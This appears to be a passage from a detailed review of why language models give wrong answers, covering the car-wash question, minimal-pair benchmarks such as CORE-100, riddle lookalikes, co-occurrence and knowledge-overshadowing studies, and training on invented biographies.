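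The published figures do not exactly fit a constant shift. In five of the seven models, the gap between the two errands was larger at 10 metres than on average. For Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 at 10 metres, against an average of 4.9. The errand therefore lowered the curve and also somewhat reduced the influence of distance. A correlation does not reflect this reduction, because it compares the shapes of two curves and not their steepness. The clear errors are the positive scores at short distances. A slope is not an error in itself, since it is reasonable to be more confident about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres.

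Another weakness of the coffee comparison is that only the car-wash question mentions a car. The word "car" may make "drive" a more likely answer even if the model doesn't represent that the car has to be there. A question about buying a gift card at the car wash would be a better comparison, because it keeps most of the words but doesn't require the car.

Li and colleagues found similar curves for a petrol station and a tyre shop, but the tyre question is a doubtful test. It describes a flat tyre and a shop 80 metres away, and the researchers count "drive" as correct, even though elsewhere in the paper they give driving on a flat tyre as an example of something one should not do.

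### Which constraints models miss

The car wash question involves one kind of hidden constraint, and the researchers' Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) covers five. Each conflicts with a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price. The researchers ran each of the 500 prompts ten times on 14 models and had another model grade the answers. The table shows accuracy on the 142 basic questions in which the constraint applies.

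| Constraint | Example | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5 | 29.4–91.1 |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7 | 72.9–90.0 |
| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9 | 73.9–92.6 |
| Capability | One person cannot carry a sofa on foot | 91.0 | 70.0–100.0 |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3 | 84.1–96.9 |

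Presence was the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Some strong models also struggled, with GPT-5.4 scoring 60.6% and DeepSeek R1 scoring 57.8%.

For 19 scenarios, the researchers also wrote versions with a strong, medium and weak cue. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 metres from the front door in the strong version, a ten-minute walk away in the medium version and two miles away in the weak version. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened, as expected if the cue favours an answer that conflicts with the constraint.

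HOB also has versions of its questions in which the constraint no longer applies. In the car-wash scenario, the person now wants to pick up a gift card, so walking is fine. Average accuracy on these versions was 73.9%, against 84.2% when the constraint applied. The main scores may therefore overstate how well models apply the constraint, since some may have chosen "drive" out of caution, without taking the errand into account. HOB's data are not enough to tell whether they did, because the two versions of a question differ by about ten words in length on average and often in several details.

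### How plain accuracy rewards caution

CORE-100, the researchers' second benchmark, uses *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of questions where one small edit reverses the right answer. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the answer in one pair because a couch is too heavy to carry but a lamp is not.

Five human raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. To be included, a scenario needed at least four of the five to agree on the right choice, and it had to pass checks on its wording and the raters' confidence. One hundred scenarios passed. HOB's own car-wash scenario failed, even after a rewrite. The paper does not give the exact reason, but agreement may be harder to reach than expected. If 71.5% of people choose "drive", as in Opper's survey, at least four of five raters will choose it only 56% of the time.

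Suppose that $p_A$ is the probability that a model picks the cautious option (such as "drive") when the constraint is active, and $p_R$ is the probability that it picks the same option after the edit has removed the constraint. *Selectivity* is the difference:

$$S=p_A-p_R.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 picked the cautious option every time the constraint applied ($p_A=1.000$) and 18.4% of the time when it did not ($p_R=0.184$), so its selectivity was $S=0.816$. It would score 100% on a test made up only of questions where the constraint applied. A model with zero selectivity, which ignored the details and always chose the cautious option, would also score 100%. Averaged over both versions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 90.8% of the time, so the 100% score overstates its performance by about 9 points.

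The table gives Li and colleagues' results from July 2026, with selectivity calculated before rounding. The last column is $p_A$ on the 16 presence questions alone.

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ | $p_A$, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
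| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Plain accuracy therefore overstated every model's performance, by 4 to 11 points, and changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on plain accuracy but fourth on selectivity. Still, most models were far from applying constraints indiscriminately. In 81 of the 100 pairs, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 usually changed its answer correctly.

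The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Someone who walks to the car wash cannot wash the car, but driving 50 metres to buy a gift card only wastes a little petrol. A model that tends to choose the cautious option when a question is unclear may be giving sensible advice, even though it loses points on these questions.

The raters score higher than nine of the ten models, but the comparison favours the raters because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions and excluded those on which people disagreed. Even so, the 95% intervals for the four most selective models include the raters' score.

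Presence again had the lowest average $p_A$ across the ten models, at 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for every other kind of constraint. When a question asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. That conclusion holds for GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right in this format. The researchers acknowledge that the viral question may have been in the models' training data.

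### Whether prompts fix the problem

Instructions can change the answer. In an earlier study, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times without instructions, and it never recommended driving, the correct answer. With a short prompt telling it to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result, it recommended driving in 85% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored zero in Opper's repeated test. Wunderlich writes of the models that scored zero that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them", which is too strong if ten lines of general advice can produce it.

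Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 of 100 runs with the same short prompt. The advice worked much less well inside the 60-line prompt of InterviewMate, the interview-coaching product that Jo works on. The model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its conclusion before it reasons. This is plausible, but comparing two whole prompts does not isolate the effect of those lines. The trials also used only the original question, so they do not show whether the short prompt made the model consider the car or just made it more inclined to say "drive".

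Li and colleagues ran the paired version of this test on four models. They tried three added instructions, which told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction reliably raised selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its score by 0.04. A fourth instruction asked the model to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 picked the cautious option far more often when no constraint applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its plain accuracy barely changed, so an unpaired test would have missed the drop in selectivity.

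The researchers also describe a fix that seemed to work on HOB but not on CORE-100. When GPT-5.4 had to list the necessary conditions, the share of HOB prompts it got right all ten times rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, but its selectivity on CORE-100 fell by 0.04. Extra caution does not explain the gain on HOB, because GPT-5.4 improved both where the constraint applied (71.8% to 82.4%) and where it did not (58.9% to 70.9%).

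The answer format may account for part of the difference. CORE-100 asks for the answer on the first line of the reply, so a model that does no thinking beforehand answers before listing any conditions. Jo suspects that this order also hurts the short prompt. CORE-100's result is therefore good evidence against these instructions in this format, but weaker evidence about prompts that let the model reason first.

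Grading can introduce the same bias towards caution. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions described the constraint even for questions where it no longer applied, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong. It made no mistakes when the instructions gave only the question, the right answer and the reply to be graded.

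### Riddles with the trick removed

The form of a question can also be a cue. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks describes a run in which DeepSeek R1 reached "drive" in its thinking, then treated the question as a riddle and ended with "walk". One run proves little, but *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) systematically tested whether a riddle-like form draws models away from a plain answer.

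Researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. In another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each. This is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version, they catch four fish, and the group is four people.

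Nine models answered each question ten times with thinking switched off. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the lookalikes. In 90.8% of the errors on the lookalikes, the answer assumed a trick that wasn't there. All nine models did worse on the lookalikes, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 96.0% to 86.0%.

To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to answer the lookalike correctly. The second effect was modest, as remembering the original better by one standard deviation would lower a 50% chance of answering the lookalike correctly to about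 43%.

This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison between models because it is based on which riddles each model has memorised. A more capable model might both memorise more riddles and solve more of them, but general ability would not explain why models fail more often on the lookalikes of riddles they have memorised. Memorisation does not make failure inevitable, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still gave a literal answer to most of the lookalikes.

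People showed the opposite pattern. The researchers gave 100 adults three real riddles and three lookalikes each, with no time limit. The participants got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the lookalikes. The researchers discarded the eight trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, but kept all the riddles that models had memorised. On the real riddles, therefore, people had to work out the answer, while models may have recalled it. The lookalikes allow a fairer comparison, because neither people nor models are likely to have seen them before.

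Some lookalikes are strange questions. One asks what is not full of holes and can still hold water, and any bucket is a correct answer. Someone who hears "How is this possible?" after an ordinary sequence of events might reasonably suspect a catch. Many pairs also differ in more than one detail. In one riddle about three dangerous doors, the researchers changed both how long a lion had gone without food and what lay behind another door. They partly allowed for these problems by accepting unexpected answers that made logical sense, and people handled the same odd wording far better than most models did.

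In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. They call a typical failure "phantom recall", in which a model gives the stock solution to a puzzle it no longer fits. In one classic riddle, the safest room is the one with lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When the researchers changed three years to three days, one model still chose the lions' room, explaining that the lions would be dead or too weak to attack.

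The best of the six commercial models, OpenAI's o3, solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles, and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers report that the models scored near-perfectly on the original puzzles and that people did better than the models on the altered ones, but their main text gives no figures for either, so the size of the models' drop is unclear.

Some of the answer keys are also open to dispute. In one altered puzzle, a dog crosses a river in the rain without getting any fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald, and the marking guide rejects other explanations, even plausible ones. In another, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to meet head-on. The expected answer is zero, because all three go the same way. Several models answered three-quarters,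 which is right if the ants choose their directions at random. One response stated this interpretation explicitly. Such an answer may come from a memorised puzzle or from a reasonable correction of what looks like a typing error.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also found that a prompt forbidding memorised solutions and unstated assumptions raised the scores of five open models by 5 to 10 points. As with the car wash, a paired test would be more informative, because a prompt that makes a model read everything literally should help with altered puzzles but may lower scores on originals that need an inventive answer.

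### Inactive or outweighed knowledge

These experiments give good evidence that the cue affects the answer. When Li and colleagues kept the errand the same and changed only the distance, the models' preference between walking and driving changed too. The riddle studies show a similar effect for familiar wording, although their edits were less precise. Finding out whether such cues matter because they are common in training text requires a comparison with that text.

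It is harder to tell why the fact that the car must be at the car wash did not prevent the error. The model may never have activated this fact, or it may have activated it but given it too little weight against the short distance. Either would lead to the answer "walk". The shift between the coffee and car-wash curves does not show which happened, because the word "car" alone might produce that shift.

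CORE-100 includes versions that spell out the constraint, for example by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97%, while an irrelevant remark about the couch's cover made almost no difference. The added clause may have supplied a fact that the model had failed to activate, or it may have given more weight to a fact that was already active, so this result does not separate the two possibilities either.

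In some replies, the models' written reasons show that the relevant fact was available, at least by the time the model wrote it down, but did not determine the answer. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense for an automatic wash that requires the car to go through, and then chose "walk". In one of Jo's sets of 20 runs, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving. Four other replies recommended driving without mentioning this. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and went along with the request anyway in 21.7% of cases.

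However, a model's written reasons are not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Wunderlich reports that Sonar gave much the same explanation in every run, based on the energy needed to produce the food a walker burns. In the first run it concluded from this that driving was better, and in the next ten it concluded that walking was better.

Neither Opper nor Li and colleagues asked for the missing fact on its own to confirm that the models knew it but failed to use it, although this is safe to assume for a fact as basic as the one about the car wash. Wu and colleagues did ask separately, and found that models could often state the relevant fact once the misleading task was removed. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. But their check covered cases in which a model had recognised the problem and complied anyway, so success was to be expected.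 It provides weaker evidence about cases in which a model carried out the whole request without objecting, which made up 32.4% of GPT-5.5's replies. In those cases, the fact may have been inactive or outweighed, and finding out which requires measurements inside the network.

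## Errors compared with what is common in the training text

If a short distance favours "walk" because the two usually appear together in training text, a model's errors should follow what is common in that text. Researchers can check this directly only where the text is public. They usually count *co-occurrence*, the number of documents in which two names or words both appear.

### Rare facts and common companions

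Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that name both a question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

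Models seem to have difficulty with questions about rare facts because they have to recall the facts, not because the questions themselves are harder. People who could see the source text did best on the rarest facts, and so did smaller models when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of the documents directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then trained a second after deleting every document that named both the subject and the answer for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, where the first model was already poor. The deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse overall. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30%, would have shown how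 much of the fall was due to having less text.

The experiment shows that models depend on these documents, but it doesn't show what they learn from them, because deleting all the documents removes both statements of the fact and passages that only mention the two names together. When the researchers read 300 of the documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

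Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure of popularity that is easier to obtain, the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They wrote about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. The largest GPT-Neo model, with 20 billion weights, answered 25% correctly, and a version of GPT-3 answered 35%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, they scored 16% and 19%, so most of GPT-3's advantage came from popular facts. When the answer was a country, accuracy was high and popularity made little difference. Mallen and colleagues suspect that models often guess such answers from clues in the subject's name.

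Both studies largely treat a wrong answer as a fact the model did not learn, but some of the missed facts may have been stored. When Mallen and colleagues had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering, its accuracy rose considerably, although it stayed low on less popular subjects. In WikiProfile, too, rarity accounted for more recall failures than encoding failures. Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated from the BLOOM models to estimate how many weights a model would need to match people on rare facts. They give one quintillion ($10^{18}$) in their analysis but one quadrillion ($10^{15}$) in their introduction. These estimates now look too pessimistic. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 60% of WikiProfile's rare facts, although the two studies define "rare" differently.

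Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers with the training text, which neither of the previous two studies did. They had models complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is", and counted how often subjects and answers appeared in the same document in the Pile, the public collection of text on which the models had trained. In 38% of the errors made by GPT-J 6B, the largest of these models, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right one did. For example, the model completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, instead of Nokia, which appears with it in 1,744.

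This share rose from 0% when the right answer appeared in every document about the subject to 95% when it appeared in about 1% of them. Much of that rise is automatic, because no wrong answer can be more common than a right answer that appears in every document, and almost any wrong answer will be more common than a right answer that hardly appears at all. The frequency of the wrong answers is more informative. When the right answer appeared in about 1% of the subject's documents, the model's wrong answer appeared in 26% of them on average.

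That still doesn't show that the link with the subject caused the error. GPT-J 6B gave Tokyo instead of Kyoto as the place where Yutaka Abe died, and Tokyo appears with his name in more documents (43, against 14 for Kyoto). But Tokyo is also common in general, so a model that had only narrowed the answer to a Japanese city might produce it without any link to Abe. Comparing each wrong answer with equally common words that rarely appear with the subject would help separate these explanations.

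Relying on co-occurrence often gives the right answer, which may be why training doesn't remove this tendency. Kang and Choi tested a rule that ignores the question's meaning and picks the candidate that appears most often with the subject. When the candidates were limited to answers that fit the relation, such as cities for a birthplace, the rule was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J 6B. They also fine-tuned the model on data without the facts whose subject and answer appeared together most. This helped the model learn the rare facts in the fine-tuning set but didn't help it recall other rare facts.

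Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that the problem starts during learning. Models fine-tuned on a few texts about new facts tend to learn which words occur together instead of the association the text states.

### When one set of statements overshadows another

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled the training text to study how facts interfere with each other. In *knowledge overshadowing*, a common association displaces a rarer one that shares part of its wording. In one of their examples, a Qwen model was asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning and answered "Yoshua Bengio", who is well known in machine learning but is not African.

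The formal definition uses a common set of $m$ statements and a rare set of $n$, with $m>n$. All the statements share some wording, $X$. Each common statement adds a distinguishing part $x_a$ and leads to the answer $Y_a$, while each rare one adds $x_b$ and leads to $Y_b$. In a simple example from the paper, the shared word is "Happy". "Happy New" leads to "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". If a model continues "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the common statement has overshadowed the rare one.

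Zhang and colleagues measure this with the *relative hallucination rate*:

$$R=\frac{p(Y_a\mid X,x_b)}{p(Y_a\mid X,x_a)}.$$

The rate is the probability of giving the common answer where it is wrong, divided by the probability of giving it where it is right. For example, a model that writes "Year" 90% of the time after "Happy New" and 45% of the time after "Happy Groundhog" would have a rate of 0.5. At a rate of 1, the distinguishing word doesn't change how often the model gives the common answer.

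The researchers trained models on sentences made of randomly chosen tokens, so that earlier knowledge could not help, and varied three quantities. The first was relative popularity, $P=m/n$, from 2 to 100. The second was relative length, $L$, which is the number of tokens in the shared wording and the distinguishing part together, divided by the number in the distinguishing part alone. A single decisive word in a long sentence gives a high $L$. The third was model size, $S$, from 160 million to 13 billion weights. They report that the error rate rose with the logarithm of each:

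$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c},$$

where the Greek letters and the quantities with subscript $c$ are constants fitted to the data. A logarithm means that each doubling adds the same amount. If going from 5:1 to 10:1 raised $R$ by 0.06, so would going from 50:1 to 100:1. The pattern can hold only over a limited range, because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

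The team then fine-tuned models on invented facts in ordinary language and used the fitted curves to predict the error rates. The predictions were off by 8% on average, so a true rate of 50% might be predicted as 46% or 54%. In one task, the model learned five statements about events in Dubai and one about an event in Istanbul, then had to give each event's location.

The popularity results are the most useful because they separate the effect of competition from the effect of rarity. The reported size of each fine-tuning dataset, 1,980 statements, matches a design in which every group contains one rare statement and between 2 and 100 common ones. Raising $P$ therefore gave the rare statement more competitors without making it appear less often. Studies of natural text can't easily separate the two effects, because a rare fact usually appears in fewer documents and also has stronger competitors.

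The task is also rather artificial. The Istanbul statement is about a company moving its headquarters from Paris to London, so nothing in its meaning suggests Istanbul, and a model has to memorise an arbitrary exception to "Dubai". A request for an African researcher, by contrast, contains a meaningful condition, which a model may fail to apply for other reasons.

The claim that larger models overshadow more is less secure. The size comparison mixes several model families, which differ in more than size. In the fine-tuning runs, models with up to 2.8 billion weights processed 16 examples per update, while three of the larger models, with 6 or 7 billion, processed one per update at the same learning rate. That difference might explain some of the apparent effect of size. The law also compares models trained on the same small dataset, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text.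 In WikiProfile, the larger Gemma models directly recalled a greater share of the facts they had encoded.

For natural text, the evidence is mostly examples. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, correctly named Fei-Fei Li but also listed two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Zhang and colleagues counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. A count of zero would suggest that the model lacked the information, rather than that more common information competed with it. However, the model's correct answer suggests that the count missed some mentions of women.

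### Amplifying the word that the model underweighted

The same team proposed a remedy that needs no further training, called CoDA. It hides one token of the prompt at a time and checks how much the probabilities of the next token change. If hiding "African" barely changes them, the method treats "African" as overshadowed. It then scores each plausible next token $y$ by comparing the full prompt $X$ with the version $X'$ that lacks the word:

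$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X').$$

Suppose a familiar name has a probability of 0.30 with "African" in the prompt and 0.40 without it, while a less familiar name has a probability of 0.05 with it and 0.01 without it. Ordinary greedy decoding picks the familiar name. The familiar name's CoDA score is $\ln(0.30/0.40)\approx-0.29$ and the less familiar name's is $\ln(0.05/0.01)\approx1.61$, so CoDA picks the less familiar name.

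In tests on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, CoDA beat greedy decoding on every task. The MemoTrap benchmark includes requests to end a famous proverb with an unusual word, such as ending "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". Llama's accuracy there rose from 28.8% to 41.9%. On NQ-Swap, where the prompt contains information that conflicts with what the model learned, Llama's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 26.8%, though both models still failed most questions. Mistral's accuracy on the random-token statements rose from 21.6% to 49.5%. Each of these is the largest gain on its benchmark, and the smallest gain on any task was 5.5 points.

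CoDA offers some evidence on whether a neglected word has no effect on the model's output probabilities or an effect that is outweighed. The method can only amplify differences that the word already makes to those probabilities, so where it recovers the right answer, the word must have had some effect, but too little to decide the output. In MemoTrap and NQ-Swap, however, the prompt contains the answer, so CoDA may help mainly by making the model more likely to copy it. Those gains are weak evidence about facts that a model must recall from its weights.

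### The key–task model

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more general theory of how frequency produces errors. They describe answering as two hidden steps. The model first identifies a *key*, a feature of the prompt that indicates what kind of problem it is, then retrieves a *task*, the relation or procedure associated with that key. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $z$ combines all the possible pairs:

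$$P(y\mid z)=\sum_{k,t}P(k,t\mid z)\,P(y\mid z,k,t),$$

where $k$ is a key and $t$ a task. Each pair starts with a prior probability based on how often it occurred in training text. An error follows when a common but irrelevant pair outweighs the one that the question requires.

This can happen at either step. In the car-wash question, the model may use "50 metres" as the key instead of the correct key, "car wash". Another prompt describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The model may retrieve the usual link between relativity and Einstein and ignore the "not".

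Ordinary probability theory shows how a familiar answer can survive good evidence against it. As an illustration, suppose that training text favours Einstein over Fermi by 20 to 1 and that the clause about relativity favours Fermi by 10 to 1. Then

$$\frac{20}{1}\times\frac{1}{10}=\frac{2}{1}.$$

If Einstein starts ahead by 20 to 1 and the clause favours Fermi by 10 to 1, Einstein is still ahead by 2 to 1. If the clause favoured Fermi by 100 to 1, Fermi would be ahead by 5 to 1. A model that combines the prior and the evidence this way makes errors when it gives the evidence too little weight relative to the prior.

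In their proof, Hu and colleagues assume that once the prompt has narrowed the choice to two keys, the rest of the prompt does not change the odds between them. They make the same assumption about tasks. In the illustration, the clause about relativity would have no effect, and Einstein would stay ahead by 20 to 1. The theorem's conclusion, that the more common pair wins, is close to what they assumed. A second theorem shows that a model that prefers the wrong answer must differ from an ideal predictor by at least a certain amount, but it does not explain why the model prefers that answer.

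The assumption also conflicts with Li and colleagues' measurements. In every model they tested, changing the errand from coffee to a car wash cut the odds of a "walk" answer by an average factor of about seven or more.

Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption will sometimes fail. They expect it to hold when two keys rarely appear together in training text, because the model has had no chance to learn which one matters. If they are right, models should make more errors on conflicts between cues that rarely appear together than on conflicts between equally common cues that often do. Testing this would require a model with public training text.

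### TrapQA

The same paper introduces TrapQA, two benchmarks for finding errors that models make despite knowing the relevant facts. The first, ScientistQA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. The model must choose between them without searching the web.

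The researchers used two separate questions to check whether the model knew the deciding fact, one about the scientist the fact rules out and one about the scientist it fits. In a further condition, they put both profiles in the prompt. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns are for questions without profiles.

| Model and thinking | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Errors when both checks were right | Errors when at least one check was wrong | Share of errors with both checks right |
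|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9 | 0.2 | 19.0 | 39.7 | 60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 37.2 | 3.4 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 10.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 27.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 19.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 34.5 | 57.6 |
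| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 37.2 | 53.0 |

In between 36% and 80% of the errors, the models answered both checks correctly but failed to use what they knew. When given profiles containing the facts, they almost never chose the wrong scientist. They could therefore compare two people well enough, but often did not retrieve the deciding fact while doing so, or gave it too little weight.

Missing knowledge still matters a good deal. Hu and colleagues point out that both checks were wrong in at most 5.5% of errors, but one missing fact may be enough to cause a mistake. A rough estimate of its effect assumes that a model knows both facts for every question and makes errors at the rate it does now when both checks are right. GPT-5.2 with low thinking would then make about two-thirds as many errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high thinking about 40% as many. The estimate also assumes that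 the questions with a missing fact are not harder in other ways.

Gemini's low error rate may also be misleading, because a Gemini model wrote the descriptions and the deciding facts. It may have chosen facts that Gemini models recall easily.

The researchers also tested whether the models tended to choose the more famous scientist. They scored each scientist's fame by the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, chose the wrong scientist 8.2% of the time when that person was the more famous one, and 13.5% of the time otherwise.

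Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a more specific association, such as one between a person and an award. That is possible, but they did not measure how common those associations are in training text. The studies of rare facts suggest a simpler explanation. To answer correctly, a model needs to recall a fact that rules out the wrong scientist, and it is more likely to do so if that scientist is famous. Fame would then help the model reject the wrong answer more than it makes the model likely to choose it.

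TrapQA's other benchmark, Real-Life Constrained QA, has 500 questions about everyday choices. The researchers took word pairs from a large database of words that people associate with each other, then had a GPT model write situations in which the association suggests an action that won't work. DeepSeek V3.2 without thinking chose wrongly on 36.4% of the questions, Claude on 16.2%, GPT on 8.8% and Gemini on 3.6%. Gemini did best even though another company's model wrote these questions, so its lead in ScientistQA probably isn't due only to which model wrote the questions there.

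The tempting action is always the wrong one, so these scores have the weakness that minimal pairs are meant to correct. The link to training text is also indirect, because the associations come from people rather than document counts.

### Why models guess at all

Frequency may help to explain which wrong answer a model gives, but not why it answers instead of saying that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes some errors likely, because no general pattern helps a model predict an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday. They also argue that later training and benchmarks encourage guessing, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

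Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns none. A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and a three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

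Together, guessing and frequency could account for many of the errors that Kang and Choi found, without any competition between stored facts. If a model has not stored where Yutaka Abe died, and abstaining scores nothing, its best option is to name a likely city, and Tokyo is a reasonable guess.

Incentives explain much less about the errors on ScientistQA. Each question requires a choice between two names, so a model could not abstain, and it had no need to guess if it knew both deciding facts. DeepSeek V3.2 without thinking chose the wrong scientist in 34.5% of the cases where it had answered the checks on both facts correctly.

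## Training models on invented facts to see when knowledge becomes usable

A model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or from training on that very question. Counting documents can't distinguish these cases, because a fact that appears on many web pages usually also appears in many wordings, and often in quizzes. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on invented facts, because they then know exactly which sentences about those facts the model trained on, and how often. Choosing the details at random also prevents the model from inferring a missing fact from the others, which remains possible with WikiProfile's questions.

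Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, invented 100,000 people. Each had a unique name and a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determined a sixth detail, the city where the person worked. The researchers turned these details into six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and ends with her job at Meta in Menlo Park.

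They trained a small GPT-2-style model, with 124 million weights, only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. The biographies of the test group had been in the training data, but questions about them had not. Only exact answers counted as correct.

### One biography per person, or five

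After reading one biography per person 540 times, the model got the first token of each detail right more than 99% of the time when continuing the biographies. On questions about the other half of the people, it scored 9.7%.

Even that figure overstates how much the model recalled. The model got 33% of the birth dates right, which accounts for 5.5 of the 9.7 points. Many of the companies have their headquarters in New York, so answering "New York" to every question about a work city would add another 2.3 points. The model therefore recalled very little about birth cities, universities, majors or employers.

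More training on the biographies didn't help. A network with 682 million weights failed in the same way after 1,350 passes through them. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Accuracy barely improved, so the failure wasn't simply due to fine-tuning erasing what the model knew. By WikiProfile's standard, this model had encoded nearly all the facts but could recall almost none of them.

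The researchers then changed the biographies and repeated the experiment.

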